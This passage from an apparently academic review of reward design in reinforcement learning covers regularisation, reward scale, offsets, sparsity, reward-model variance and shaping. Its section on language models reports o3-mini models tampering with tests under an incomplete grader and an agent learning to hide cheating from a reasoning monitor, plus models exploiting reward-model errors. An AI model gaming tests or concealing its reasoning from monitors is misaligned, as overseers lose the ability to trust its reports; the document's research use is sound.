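| 0 | 7.738 | 7.961 | Long | 90% |
| 0.050 | 7.512 | 7.625 | Long | 76% |
| 0.100 | 7.285 | 7.288 | Long | 51% |
| 0.102 | 7.276 | 7.274 | Short | 50% |
| 0.150 | 7.059 | 6.951 | Short | 25% |
| 0.200 | 6.833 | 6.615 | Short | 10% |

Xu proves that, under entropy regularisation with weight α, a reward change of size ‖ΔR‖ can shift at most a share ‖ΔR‖/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state from some actions to others. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.95, a reward change of 0.001 can shift at most 10 percent of the probability. For changes of 0.01 or more, the limit is at least 100 percent, so it does not restrict the shift.

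The drawback is that the policy sometimes takes actions that could be identified as worse. In the table, an agent without a step penalty takes the worse route about 10 percent of the time, which lowers its average return by only 0.02. The loss can be much larger when there are many bad options. Suppose one answer out of 1,000 is correct and earns a reward of 1, the others earn 0, and the reference model gives all of them the same probability. The best policy picks the correct answer 96 percent of the time when β is 0.1, but only 13 percent of the time when β is 0.2.

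*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a different drawback of a low β when the model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. Training then favors a model with even a slightly higher share of valid answers over one that stays closer to the reference model. The models with the highest share of valid answers tend to repeat a few safe ones, so training can destroy the variety that the KL penalty was supposed to protect. This prediction is qualitative, not a measurement.

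*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising expected return, which KL regularisation only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing it, so that the policy chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 1.01 would then have probabilities of 49.8 and 50.2 percent. This also removes the jump, but an answer worth half as much as the best one would still appear half as often as the best one.

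### Training for uncertain rewards

Reward-robust training addresses the problem more directly. The designer specifies a set of plausible reward functions, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set, as if an opponent chose the reward function after seeing the policy.

For certain sets of rewards, entropy regularisation is equivalent to maximising the worst-case return against an opponent who changes the rewards. The opponent has a limited budget and lowers the rewards most for the actions that the policy takes most often. In a single decision with an entropy weight of 1 and a budget of ε, the opponent can lower the expected reward of a deterministic policy by up to ε. If the policy chooses evenly between two actions, the opponent can lower it by only ε − 0.69, where 0.69 is the policy's entropy, log 2. The equivalence guarantees a worst-case return,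 but the agent may still behave differently after a reward change.

In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) observe that such sets contain many rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. These rewards all rank policies in the same order, so moving between them doesn't help the opponent. They therefore replace each group of equivalent rewards with a single representative. This clearly raised the worst-case return in a small grid world where they could simulate the opponent directly.

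For larger tasks, they used the link to regularisation instead. They trained agents using PPO with an entropy or KL term. In some runs, they also trained a network to learn a potential and subtracted the resulting shaping from the reward. Subtracting the shaping raised the average return on all eight tasks, with five seeds each, by 9 to 38 percent with the entropy term and 12 to 108 percent with the KL term.

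Liu and colleagues then corrupted the training reward for four simulated walking and running robots. Whenever the reward was zero or negative, they added a random bonus, so that moving backwards could pay. They evaluated the trained agents on the original reward. With an average bonus of 3 and the entropy term, three of the robots had these returns:

| Robot | PPO, original reward | PPO, corrupted reward | Shaping removed, original reward | Shaping removed, corrupted reward |
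|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,905 | 1,187 | 3,215 | 2,288 |
| Walker2d | 2,862 | −260 | 3,386 | −188 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,387 | −314 | 1,626 | −138 |

Hopper kept 71 percent of its return with the shaping removed and 41 percent without this step. The other two robots failed either way. With Hopper's entropy weight of 0.01 and γ of 0.99, Xu's formula gives a useful limit only for reward changes below 0.0002, so a bonus of 3 is far outside the range where smoothing offers protection.

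The gains probably come from PPO learning better within its training budget, not from a more robust objective. Shaping shifts every policy's return equally, so the regularised objective has the same best policy with or without it, unless the learned potential is non-zero when an episode ends. All the agents in these comparisons had an entropy or KL term, so the results don't show how much protection regularisation provides.

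### Algorithms that stop before the optimum

Like the shaping theorems, this theory describes optimal policies, which real training may never reach. Xu acknowledges this limitation and leaves the combined effect of the reward and the algorithm to future work.

Stopping training early makes the learned policy change more gradually as the reward changes, much as regularisation does, but the jump returns with longer training. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers, has one adjustable score for each, and starts at even odds. It follows the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1. After 1,000 updates, it picks the first answer 62 percent of the time if that answer's reward is higher by 0.01, and 38 percent of the time if the second answer's reward is higher by 0.01. After 100,000 updates, those figures are 99.5 and 0.5 percent.

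Value-based algorithms such as DQN offer less protection. They take the action with the highest estimated value from the start of training, so their policy can switch suddenly at any stage. The switch happens where the estimated values tie, which may not be where the true Q-values tie.

Real gradients are also noisy. When two answers tie exactly, this noise can push the policy towards either, so runs with different seeds may end with different behaviour under the same reward. Xu suggests that this noise contributes to the variation between training runs.

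### Applying the theory to language models

Xu uses the theory to explain several published experiments on language models. Most of these experiments show that an incomplete reward trains the wrong behaviour, but not that a small reward change near a tie caused a sudden switch.

The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's o3-mini models on programming tasks. When the grader checked only whether the code passed its tests, the models learned to tamper with the tests, and cheating attempts rose to nearly 80 percent. With a grader that penalised tampering, they learned not to cheat. This supports the "clever slacker" explanation, because the incomplete grader rewarded cheating. However, a penalty for tampering is a substantial change to the reward, so the result does not show what happens after a small one.

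In a follow-up experiment, researchers penalised an agent when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent passed more tests honestly, but it also learned to cheat without revealing this in its reasoning, so the monitor rarely caught it. Xu interprets this as an abrupt jump from open to hidden cheating, but acknowledges that the size of the reward change is unknown. The shift could also have been gradual, with reasoning that escaped the monitor becoming more common because it earned more reward.

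Xu's explanation for poor instruction-following is also uncertain. Fu and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, while the share of its answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. Three other models changed in the same directions. Xu attributes the decline in instruction-following to a tie in reward between correct answers that follow the instructions and correct answers that do not. But a tie alone does not explain why all four models became worse at following instructions. Perhaps the constraints made the problems harder, so ignoring them earned more reward, or perhaps the models gradually lost a skill that training no longer rewarded.

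Xu's example of a useful tie-breaker is a reward that controls the length of a model's reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for each token, or piece of a word, above or below a target length. The models learned to keep to the target without losing accuracy. For small deviations, the penalty acts as a tie-breaker between correct answers. But it can also outweigh correctness, because a correct answer that misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of the right length.

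Human feedback can favour answers that only seem correct. After Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human preferences, its score from human evaluators rose by 9.4 points but its score against the correct answers fell by 1.8 points, so the training reward and the true objective had diverged. Xu's description of the change as a leap to a persuasive style is an interpretation, because comparing the model before and after training cannot show whether the change was sudden.

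Xu also experimented on a 72-billion-parameter model, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model led to large differences on several safety and values benchmarks. So did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data while keeping the original reward models. But Xu compares one trained model per condition and does not say how large the modification was, so chance or a larger change than intended could account for the differences. A stronger test would reduce the modification in stages and train models with several random seeds at each stage. If even a negligible modification changed the policy more than a change of seed alone, that would be evidence of a jump. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic tests of this kind.

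## How reward scale, offset and sparsity affect learning

Training on two reward functions with the same optimal policy can still produce different policies, because a learning algorithm computes its updates from the rewards themselves. Larger rewards cause larger updates, adding a constant to every reward changes the values the critic has to predict, and rewards that are nearly always zero may give the algorithm nothing to learn from.

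### How scale enters the updates

Multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies all Q-values, the critic's errors and the updates to the last layer of its network by 10. The updates to the lower layers can grow a hundredfold. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that, under ordinary gradient descent, these updates are proportional to the error multiplied by the last layer's weights. Both grow with the values the network has to predict. A learning rate that suited the original rewards may then be far too high.

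Optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp remove much of this effect by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients. But each weight then moves about the same distance per update whatever the reward scale, so a critic whose predictions start near zero needs more updates to reach larger values. Until then, its errors distort the advantages that the policy learns from.

With an entropy bonus, the reward scale also affects how random the best policy is, as in the earlier two-action example. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which presents an algorithm that maximises return and entropy together, reports that the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning for each task. On a simulated four-legged robot, small rewards led to a nearly uniform policy that failed to exploit them. Large rewards led to quick learning at first but reduced the randomness that the agent needed for exploration.

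*Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (2019) notes that the entropy weight and reward scale affect the best policy only through their ratio. Multiplying both by 10 leaves that policy unchanged. According to *SACn* (2025), a later version of soft actor-critic adjusts the weight during training to keep the entropy above a chosen minimum. This can compensate for a change of reward scale in the policy's objective, but the critic still has to predict larger values when rewards are scaled up.

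### Experiments on reward scale

By 2017, researchers were often multiplying rewards by a constant such as 0.1 to improve the results of DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that learns Q-values and trains a policy to output the action with the highest one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested several multipliers on simulated robots, using five seeds per setting. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, DDPG failed to learn with multipliers below 0.01. The effect of the multiplier changed when they added layer normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network. This suggests that the problem lay in how the networks learn. However, the results were inconsistent across tasks.

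In another experiment, Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO, PPO's predecessor, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found that the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. Modest differences between reward multipliers tested with five seeds may therefore be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for a complete failure to learn.

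Reward scaling also had a large effect on PPO. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained it ten times per setting for a million steps. Scaling more than doubled the average reward on the Humanoid, Walker and Hopper robot tasks. Multiplying rewards by a suitable constant worked just as well as the more complicated scheme from earlier work, which divides rewards by the standard deviation of cumulative returns. The benefit therefore came from the size of the rewards, not from continual adjustment.

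Hsu and colleagues suspect that the critic's starting values caused this result. The policy update alone does not explain it. PPO programs commonly standardise the advantages in each batch, so the reward scale would cancel out if the critic's predictions grew in proportion to the rewards. But a new critic predicts values near zero. If the rewards are much larger, the first advantages mostly reflect the rewards that happened to follow an action, not whether those rewards were better than expected. The three tasks that gained most were also those where scaling changed the early advantages most. This fits their explanation, but a direct test would change the critic's starting values without changing the rewards.

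More recent experiments still find strong sensitivity to scale. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested A2C, a basic policy-gradient algorithm with a critic, on Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, A2C scored about 0.996 with the original rewards, 0.002 when they were a thousand times larger, and close to zero when they were a thousand times smaller.

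Luo also tested Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search. It scored at least 0.8 at every tested reward scale from 0.001 to 1,000. Disco103 keeps a memory of its earlier updates, and when Luo reset this memory after every update, it worked only at scales from 1 to 1,000. In a miniature version of the game Breakout, it performed well at all five tested scales with or without the resets, so the sensitivity also depends on the task.

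### Offsets and the critic

Adding a constant to every reward can make estimating the time left in an episode the larger part of the critic's task, even where the optimal policy stays the same. Suppose every episode lasts 1,000 steps, γ is 0.99, and the designer adds 1 to every reward. With k steps left, this raises the value of a state by (1 − 0.99ᵏ)/(1 − 0.99), which is about 100 at the start, 63 with 100 steps left and 10 with 10 steps left. If the best action is better than the next by only 0.5, the critic has to detect that difference in values that vary by about 100. It cannot do this reliably if the agent's observations do not show the time, because a state near the end looks the same as one near the start.

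The offset also adds noise to the policy's early updates. While the critic still predicts values near zero, a positive offset makes nearly every advantage positive, so each update favours the actions the agent happened to take. These effects cancel out over many samples, but not within a small batch. Subtracting the batch's average advantage removes most of them.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant offset to every reward shifts every state's value by the same amount, for example 100 if the offset is 1 and γ is 0.99. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) observes that this shift doesn't change advantages or which action looks best, but an ordinary critic still has to learn it. It proposes training the critic to predict differences in value between states, which cancels the shift.

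A simpler remedy is to subtract a running estimate of the average reward. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that standard methods did much worse on never-ending tasks when every reward was shifted by a constant, while methods that subtracted the average were unaffected. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) confirmed that centring removes the harm from a large offset in deep reinforcement learning. Centring also raised the rate of reward on simulated robot tasks by about 11 percent on average. When episodes can end early, however, subtracting the average can change the optimal policy, just as adding any other constant can.

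### Sparse rewards and flat surfaces

Sparse rewards cause a problem that rescaling cannot fix, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. In DeepSea, a standard test of exploration, the agent moves down a square grid one row per step and chooses whether to go left or right (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022, *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*). It has to go right every time to reach the reward of 1 in the far corner. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in 1,000 episodes if the grid has 10 rows, and about once in a billion if it has 30. Each move to the right also carries a small penalty, so until the agent first reaches the corner, the rewards only encourage it to go left.

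Finding the reward once may not be enough for an agent to learn the task. Luo trained A2C for 12,000 episodes on grids of different sizes. With 12 rows, it found the reward in all 15 runs and had a final success rate of 89 percent. With 14 rows, it found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its final success rate was zero.

One can picture this difficulty by plotting expected return as a surface over the policy network's weights. Where all nearby policies have the same return, the surface is flat and its gradient is zero. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted parts of this surface for 27 common environments. They trained an agent with PPO, then shifted the weights of its best version along two random directions. At each point of a grid, usually 31 by 31, they measured the return over at least 200,000 steps.

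The reward surfaces of Atari games with frequent rewards had large, smooth hills around the trained policy, while those of games with sparse rewards tended to be flat or very noisy. The standard deviation of a policy's returns was 5.6 times the mean in Montezuma's Revenge and 7.4 times in Venture, compared with 0.5 times in Ms. Pac-Man. Repeating the procedure with 18 seeds in each of four environments gave similar surfaces every time, so the shapes are unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run. But the games differ in much more than how often they give rewards, so a stronger test would make the rewards of a single game sparser and plot its surface again.

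Sullivan and colleagues also found cliffs, where the return stays level or rises for a short distance along the gradient and then drops sharply. These cliffs come from changing the policy under a fixed reward, unlike the jumps in the previous section, which come from changing the reward. An update in the right direction can therefore ruin a good policy if it is too large.

To test whether this happens in training, Sullivan and colleagues chose 12 saved policies near such cliffs and 12 others, and trained each for another 2,048 steps. With one typical learning rate and one large update, A2C lost 7.0 percent of its reward near cliffs and gained 4.4 percent elsewhere. PPO lost 0.2 percent near cliffs and 0.1 percent elsewhere. They take this as evidence that PPO avoids cliffs. However, PPO's reward did not change by more than 0.4 percent at any setting, so PPO may have changed the policies too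 little to reach the cliffs.

A common remedy for flat regions is an exploration bonus, such as 1/√N for entering a state for the Nth time. The agent then maximises the task reward plus λ times the bonus. Scale matters again here, because λ has to suit the size of the task's rewards. Schäfer and colleagues found that small bonuses had too little effect and large ones disrupted training, and that bonuses could also fade too quickly or too slowly. They trained two policies, one to collect data using the bonus and another to learn from that data using only the task reward. This approach was less sensitive to the size of the bonus and needed up to 40 percent fewer steps in some cases, but training the second policy was still unstable on several tasks.

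### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward that scores every attempt can still leave the training objective almost flat. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model learns from a reward model, a second network that scores its answers in place of people. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the differences between scores also matters.

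They measure these differences by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the language model currently gives to a prompt. Suppose a model gives a good answer half of the time and a poor one half of the time, and almost never gives a third, terrible answer. Two reward models score these answers from −1 to 1:

| | Good answer | Poor answer | Terrible answer | Reward variance | Pairs ranked correctly |
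|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | about 0.0001 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model B | 1 | −1 | 0 | about 1 | 2 of 3 |

Reward model A ranks every pair correctly but assigns nearly the same reward to the two answers that the language model actually gives. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, a policy with one adjustable score per answer needs about 3,300 updates under reward model A to give the good answer 90 percent of the time, compared with about 33 under reward model B. A's rewards already span the full range from −1 to 1, so stretching them to fill it would not help.

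The main theorem of Razin and colleagues says that low reward variance always makes training slow. The time until the expected reward has risen by a given amount is at least

C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where C depends on the desired rise, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and the network. The bound holds whether one measures progress by the reward model or by the true reward. The proof uses the fact that when the variance is low, the gradient is small and so are its rates of change, so it cannot grow quickly after a slow start. In the example, the variance is 10,000 times lower under A, so the bound is about 22 times higher, while the actual training time is 100 times longer.

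Two further theorems cover simple policies like the one in the example. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes training fast. Which of two reward models works better can also depend on the starting policy, since a reward model may give different rewards to the usual answers of one language model but not to those of another. The theorems assume exact gradients, and they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

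To test the theory with sampled gradients, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its rankings, varying how many of the ranked answers came from Pythia itself. A sixth kept the true ranking but compressed the differences between scores. They put all rewards on a common scale before training:

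| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 50% Pythia's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, no Pythia answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best (0.94). These correlations come from only a handful of reward models,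 one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but to produce slow learning, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy in general.

Accuracy matters more when training lasts longer. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall as the language model exploited their errors. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

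Some methods sample a group of attempts at the same task and compute each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. In the extreme case where all attempts fail and earn 0, the reward variance is zero, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing. *Multimodal Generative Quantum Circuit Optimization with Verifier-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore gives failed attempts a small reward that depends on how close they came. Giving every failure the same small reward would not help, because every advantage would still be 0 when all attempts fail.

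These extra rewards have to stay small because the method emphasises hard tasks by weighting each task by the inverse of its average reward. Two tasks with average rewards of 0.01 and 0.5 have weights of 100 and 2. Adding 0.2 to every reward changes the weights to about 4.8 and 1.4, which removes most of the emphasis on the harder task.

### Clipping and normalisation

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, as DQN does, is a crude way to handle rewards that are too large, and it changes the task. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1. Two items worth 10 points each then count for twice as much as the ghost. Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that when most rewards are larger than 1, the agent learns to collect rewards often instead of maximising their sum. Clipping also leaves rewards that are too small unchanged.

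Dividing all rewards by one fixed positive number keeps their relative sizes, but the right number is hard to find. Schaul and colleagues show how simple choices fail. The standard deviation of the rewards does not account for offsets or discounting. If every reward is 1, for instance, their standard deviation is zero, although the returns may be close to 100. The standard deviation of the returns does not account for their order, so it can be the same for a value that changes smoothly and one that jumps at every step.

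They propose dividing the critic's errors by σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) × E[G²].

Here R is the reward and G is the return. The discount γ varies because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode. For example, σ is about 2.9 if every reward is 1, episodes last 1,000 steps, and γ is 0.99 before the last step. The formula has to include each new reward before the agent learns from it. Otherwise the first large reward after a long run of zeros could cause an enormous update.

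PopArt (van Hasselt et al.) standardises the values that the critic learns to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values, trains the network on (value − μ)/σ, and converts the network's output back by multiplying by σ and adding μ. Whenever μ and σ change, PopArt adjusts the last layer so that the converted predictions stay the same. Suppose the network outputs 2 when μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the predicted value is 2. If μ becomes 10 and σ becomes 5, the same output would convert to 20. PopArt adjusts the last layer so that it outputs −1.6 instead, which converts to −1.6 × 5 + 10 = 2.

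With PopArt, the critic does not have to learn the scale or average level of returns, and the rewards stay unchanged. PopArt does not remove variation in value caused by the time left in an episode, and the policy update may still be sensitive to reward scale or offset. In Luo's tests on Catch, PopArt raised A2C's score from 0.002 to 0.996 when the rewards were a thousand times larger, but the score stayed near zero when they were a thousand times smaller. One possible reason is that the entropy bonus still outweighed the tiny rewards.

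Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared clipping, PopArt and raw rewards by training A2C on 57 Atari games with eight seeds each. Raw rewards led to very poor results, even with RMSProp and a limit on gradient size. PopArt did much better, and clipping did better still. Since PopArt also controls scale, Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping did better because collecting rewards often is a good strategy in many Atari games. But in some games, such as Centipede, the agent with clipped rewards got stuck in a poor strategy and PopArt scored much higher.

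They then ran tests on 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. An agent with PopArt and several other adaptive components beat one with clipping and the usual Atari settings. This is weak evidence about the harm from clipping, because the rewards in these tasks already lay between 0 and 1, where clipping has no effect.

Hsu and colleagues found that standardising the advantages, instead of the rewards or values, improved PPO on some robot tasks and made it worse on others. The spread of the advantages fell quickly in some tasks and grew slowly in others, so dividing by it changes the effective step size during training. When a policy's actions have become almost equally good, the updates will still be the usual size, even if the remaining differences are mostly noise.

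## Why close decisions need many samples

When two actions have nearly equal Q-values, a small reward change can change which one is best. The agent also needs many trials to learn which action is better, because the returns are noisy.

Suppose an agent tries each of two actions n times. The returns of each action vary around their mean with a standard deviation of σ, and the two means differ by Δ. The average of n returns has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). A standard test accepts a difference as real if it lies more than 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. When the actions are equally good, this gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. To detect a real difference 80 percent of the time, Δ has to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations:

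Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/Δ²,

or roughly 16σ²/Δ². If Δ is a tenth of σ, the agent needs about 1,600 trials of each action. If Δ is a twentieth of σ, it needs about 6,300.

A learning agent can need fewer trials if it picks the action with the higher average instead of running a significance test. Being right 90 percent of the time then takes about 3.3σ²/Δ² trials of each action, or 330 when the action gap Δ is a tenth of σ. Halving the gap still quadruples the number of trials, and it also halves the safe radius, the reward change that a policy is sure to withstand.

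The choice between a short and a long route shows both effects. Suppose that chance events give each trip's return a standard deviation of 1:

| Step penalty | Better route | Difference in mean return | Trips needed per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Long | 0.223 | 315 |
| 0.050 | Long | 0.113 | 1,230 |
| 0.100 | Long | 0.0025 | 2.5 million |
| 0.150 | Short | 0.108 | 1,350 |
| 0.200 | Short | 0.218 | 330 |

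The number of trips needed peaks where the optimal policy switches. Taking the wrong route there reduces the reward very little, so the 2.5 million trips are worth making only if the reward leaves out something important, such as the playground on the short route.

Rescaling the reward leaves n unchanged because it multiplies Δ and σ by the same factor. Potential-based shaping also leaves n unchanged for an agent that compares full returns, because it adds the same amount to every return from a given state. Reducing the noise lowers n. In a simulator, for example, one can try both actions under the same random events. If the two returns then have a correlation of 0.9, the number of trials falls to a tenth.

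### Finding the reward at all

An agent has to find returns that differ before it can compare them. Suppose, as in the DeepSea grid, that the agent gets a reward only after making N correct two-way choices in a row, and any mistake ends the episode with a return of zero. An agent that chooses at random finds the reward about once in 2ᴺ episodes, or once in 1,024 for N = 10 and once in 1,048,576 for N = 20. After 2ᴺ episodes, it still has a 37 percent chance of having found nothing. Until it finds the reward, reducing noise in the returns would not help, because every return is exactly zero.

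If the agent also gets a reward after the tenth of 20 correct choices, it needs about 1,000 episodes to find that reward. Once it can repeat those ten choices reliably, it needs about 1,000 more to find the reward at the end, for a total of about 2,000 episodes instead of a million.

How long random exploration takes depends on how far each wrong move sets the agent back. In the row of 60 states from the first section, a wrong move takes the agent back one position, and random moves reach the far end after about 3,500 steps on average. If every wrong move sent the agent back to the start, the average would be about 10¹⁸ steps.

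Koenig and Simmons showed in a 1993 analysis, cited by Sowerby and colleagues, that when all Q-values start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the time Q-learning needs can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty of −1 per step, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. This difference in exploration probably explains why the step penalty worked better in the row of 60 states. The penalty's larger action gap came from the larger scale of the rewards, which by the formula above would not reduce the number of trials needed.

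In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially, but deep reinforcement learning often succeeds with random exploration anyway. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) explains this by how far ahead an agent has to look. Suppose an algorithm tries every sequence of k actions and finishes each one m times with random play. With two actions, k = 3 and m = 50, it needs 8 × 50 = 400 episodes per decision. The "effective horizon" combines the smallest sufficient k and m into one number. It is short in many environments because the better action does better on average even when followed by random play. Bounds based on this number correlated closely with PPO's performance in 155 environments without randomness. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the explanation to environments with randomness.

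In the task with 20 choices, looking further ahead doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed. Looking k steps ahead leaves 20 − k choices to random play, so the algorithm needs about 2ᵏ × 2²⁰⁻ᵏ = 2²⁰ episodes, or about a million, for any k.

### What a good hint saves

The ideal potential for shaping is V*(s), the highest expected return available from each state. The expected shaped reward for an action is then

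E[r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

This is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent can compare actions by looking one step ahead, without the noise of later steps. If an episode has 100 steps with equal and independent noise, a single step has a tenth of the noise of the full return, and the agent needs a hundredth as many trials. However, a designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent.

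Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much a rough guess at V* can reduce the number of samples needed. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm for small environments that counts how often it has tried each action in each state. UCBVI uses these counts to estimate the transition probabilities, gives each action a bonus that shrinks as it is tried more often, and plans with the estimates and bonuses. The bonuses keep its value estimates optimistic, so it avoids an action only once the data show that another is better.

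UCBVI-Shaped also takes a guess Ṽ(s) at the value of every state, and a factor β such that the true value V*(s) is never more than βṼ(s). It scales the exploration bonuses by Ṽ instead of by the largest possible return, and it caps every value estimate at βṼ(s).

Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. It can earn 8 on the left, and its guess for the right is 2. With β = 1.5, it can earn at most 3 on the right, so it soon stops going there and doesn't have to explore the states beyond. With β = 5, the cap on the right is 10, which is more than 8, so the agent can't use the guess to rule out either branch.

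The main theorem limits the total return that the agent loses over T episodes while it learns. Leaving out logarithms, the leading term is proportional to

H × βṼ_max × √(S × A × T),

where H is the episode length, Ṽ_max is the largest guess, A is the number of actions and S counts only the states that the guess fails to rule out. Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode. If the guess rules out half of the states, the agent can reach the same average loss in half as many episodes. The corresponding bound without a guess has H in place of βṼ_max. With 100-step episodes, β = 2 and guesses of at most 5, the bound is therefore ten times lower, which corresponds to a hundred times fewer episodes. These are upper limits, so actual savings may be smaller.

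Ruling out a branch also takes samples. If its cap lies a margin Δ below the best available value, the agent may try the branch up to about (βṼ_max/Δ)² times before ruling it out. This number grows with the inverse square of Δ, as it does when comparing two actions, so a guess that only narrowly excludes a branch saves few samples.

In experiments on three small mazes, UCBVI-Shaped lost less return during learning than plain UCBVI. The cap usually helped more than the scaled bonuses. The improvement was largest when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because the guess ruled out the other half. It was much smaller when the agent started at the end of a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Guesses with β at 1.2 and 1.5 worked about equally well, while very large values of β slowed learning. However, Gupta and colleagues made each guess by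 multiplying the true V* by random factors, so even their poor guesses contained much information about V*.

Sowerby and colleagues computed rewards that are easy to learn from. Their method takes the policy the designer wants and chooses rewards between −1 and 1 that make the intended action better than every other by the largest possible margin. It requires this margin at both the environment's real discount factor and a lower one, so that an agent that looks only a short way ahead would still choose correctly. Finding these rewards is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

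On the grid with lava, the usual rewards are −0.04 per step, 1 at the goal and −1 for lava. The program computed rewards of −0.0223, 0.6119 and −1 instead. In 100 runs of 100,000 steps each, Q-learning preferred the wrong action an average of 11,636 times with the computed rewards and 16,334 times with the usual ones.

Extra hints in the reward sometimes slowed learning. In the row of 60 states, Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state and gave −0.7 there instead of the usual −1. The subgoal reward has to be this low because a higher one would make stepping back and forth over a subgoal better than moving on. Q-learning was slower with these subgoals than with none. It was faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal than when they were all equal. It did much worse with a reward that differed in every state but had an action gap near zero.

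The linear program needs the environment's transition probabilities and the intended policy, which a designer seldom has. It is useful for showing what makes a reward easy to learn from.

### The compounding argument

Sensitivity to the reward and a shortage of data may make each other worse:

1. When samples are scarce, an agent can rarely learn from a sparse task metric.
2. Designers therefore add denser reward terms.
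3. Most such terms can change the optimal policy.
4. The same scarcity limits the number of training runs, so nobody measures well what each term does.

If all four hold, a lack of data makes designers more likely to choose a wrong reward and less able to notice the mistake.

There is good evidence that sparse metrics are hard to learn from, even with plenty of data. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on 12 tabletop tasks for 50 million steps each. The average success rate was 17 percent with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, 74 percent with the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards, and 90 percent with rewards written by their system, which uses GPT-5. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) adds that even an agent that finds a rare reward may struggle to identify which of its many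 actions earned it.

Better exploration can remove this difficulty in some settings. The most striking case comes from Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* They gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each environment, including its reward function. The agent wrote a program to act as the policy and revised it after test runs. These are the average numbers of environment steps needed to succeed in 80 percent of episodes on three navigation tasks, each with three runs:

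| Task | DQN | DreamerV3 | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | not within 10 million | 400,000 | 1,789 |
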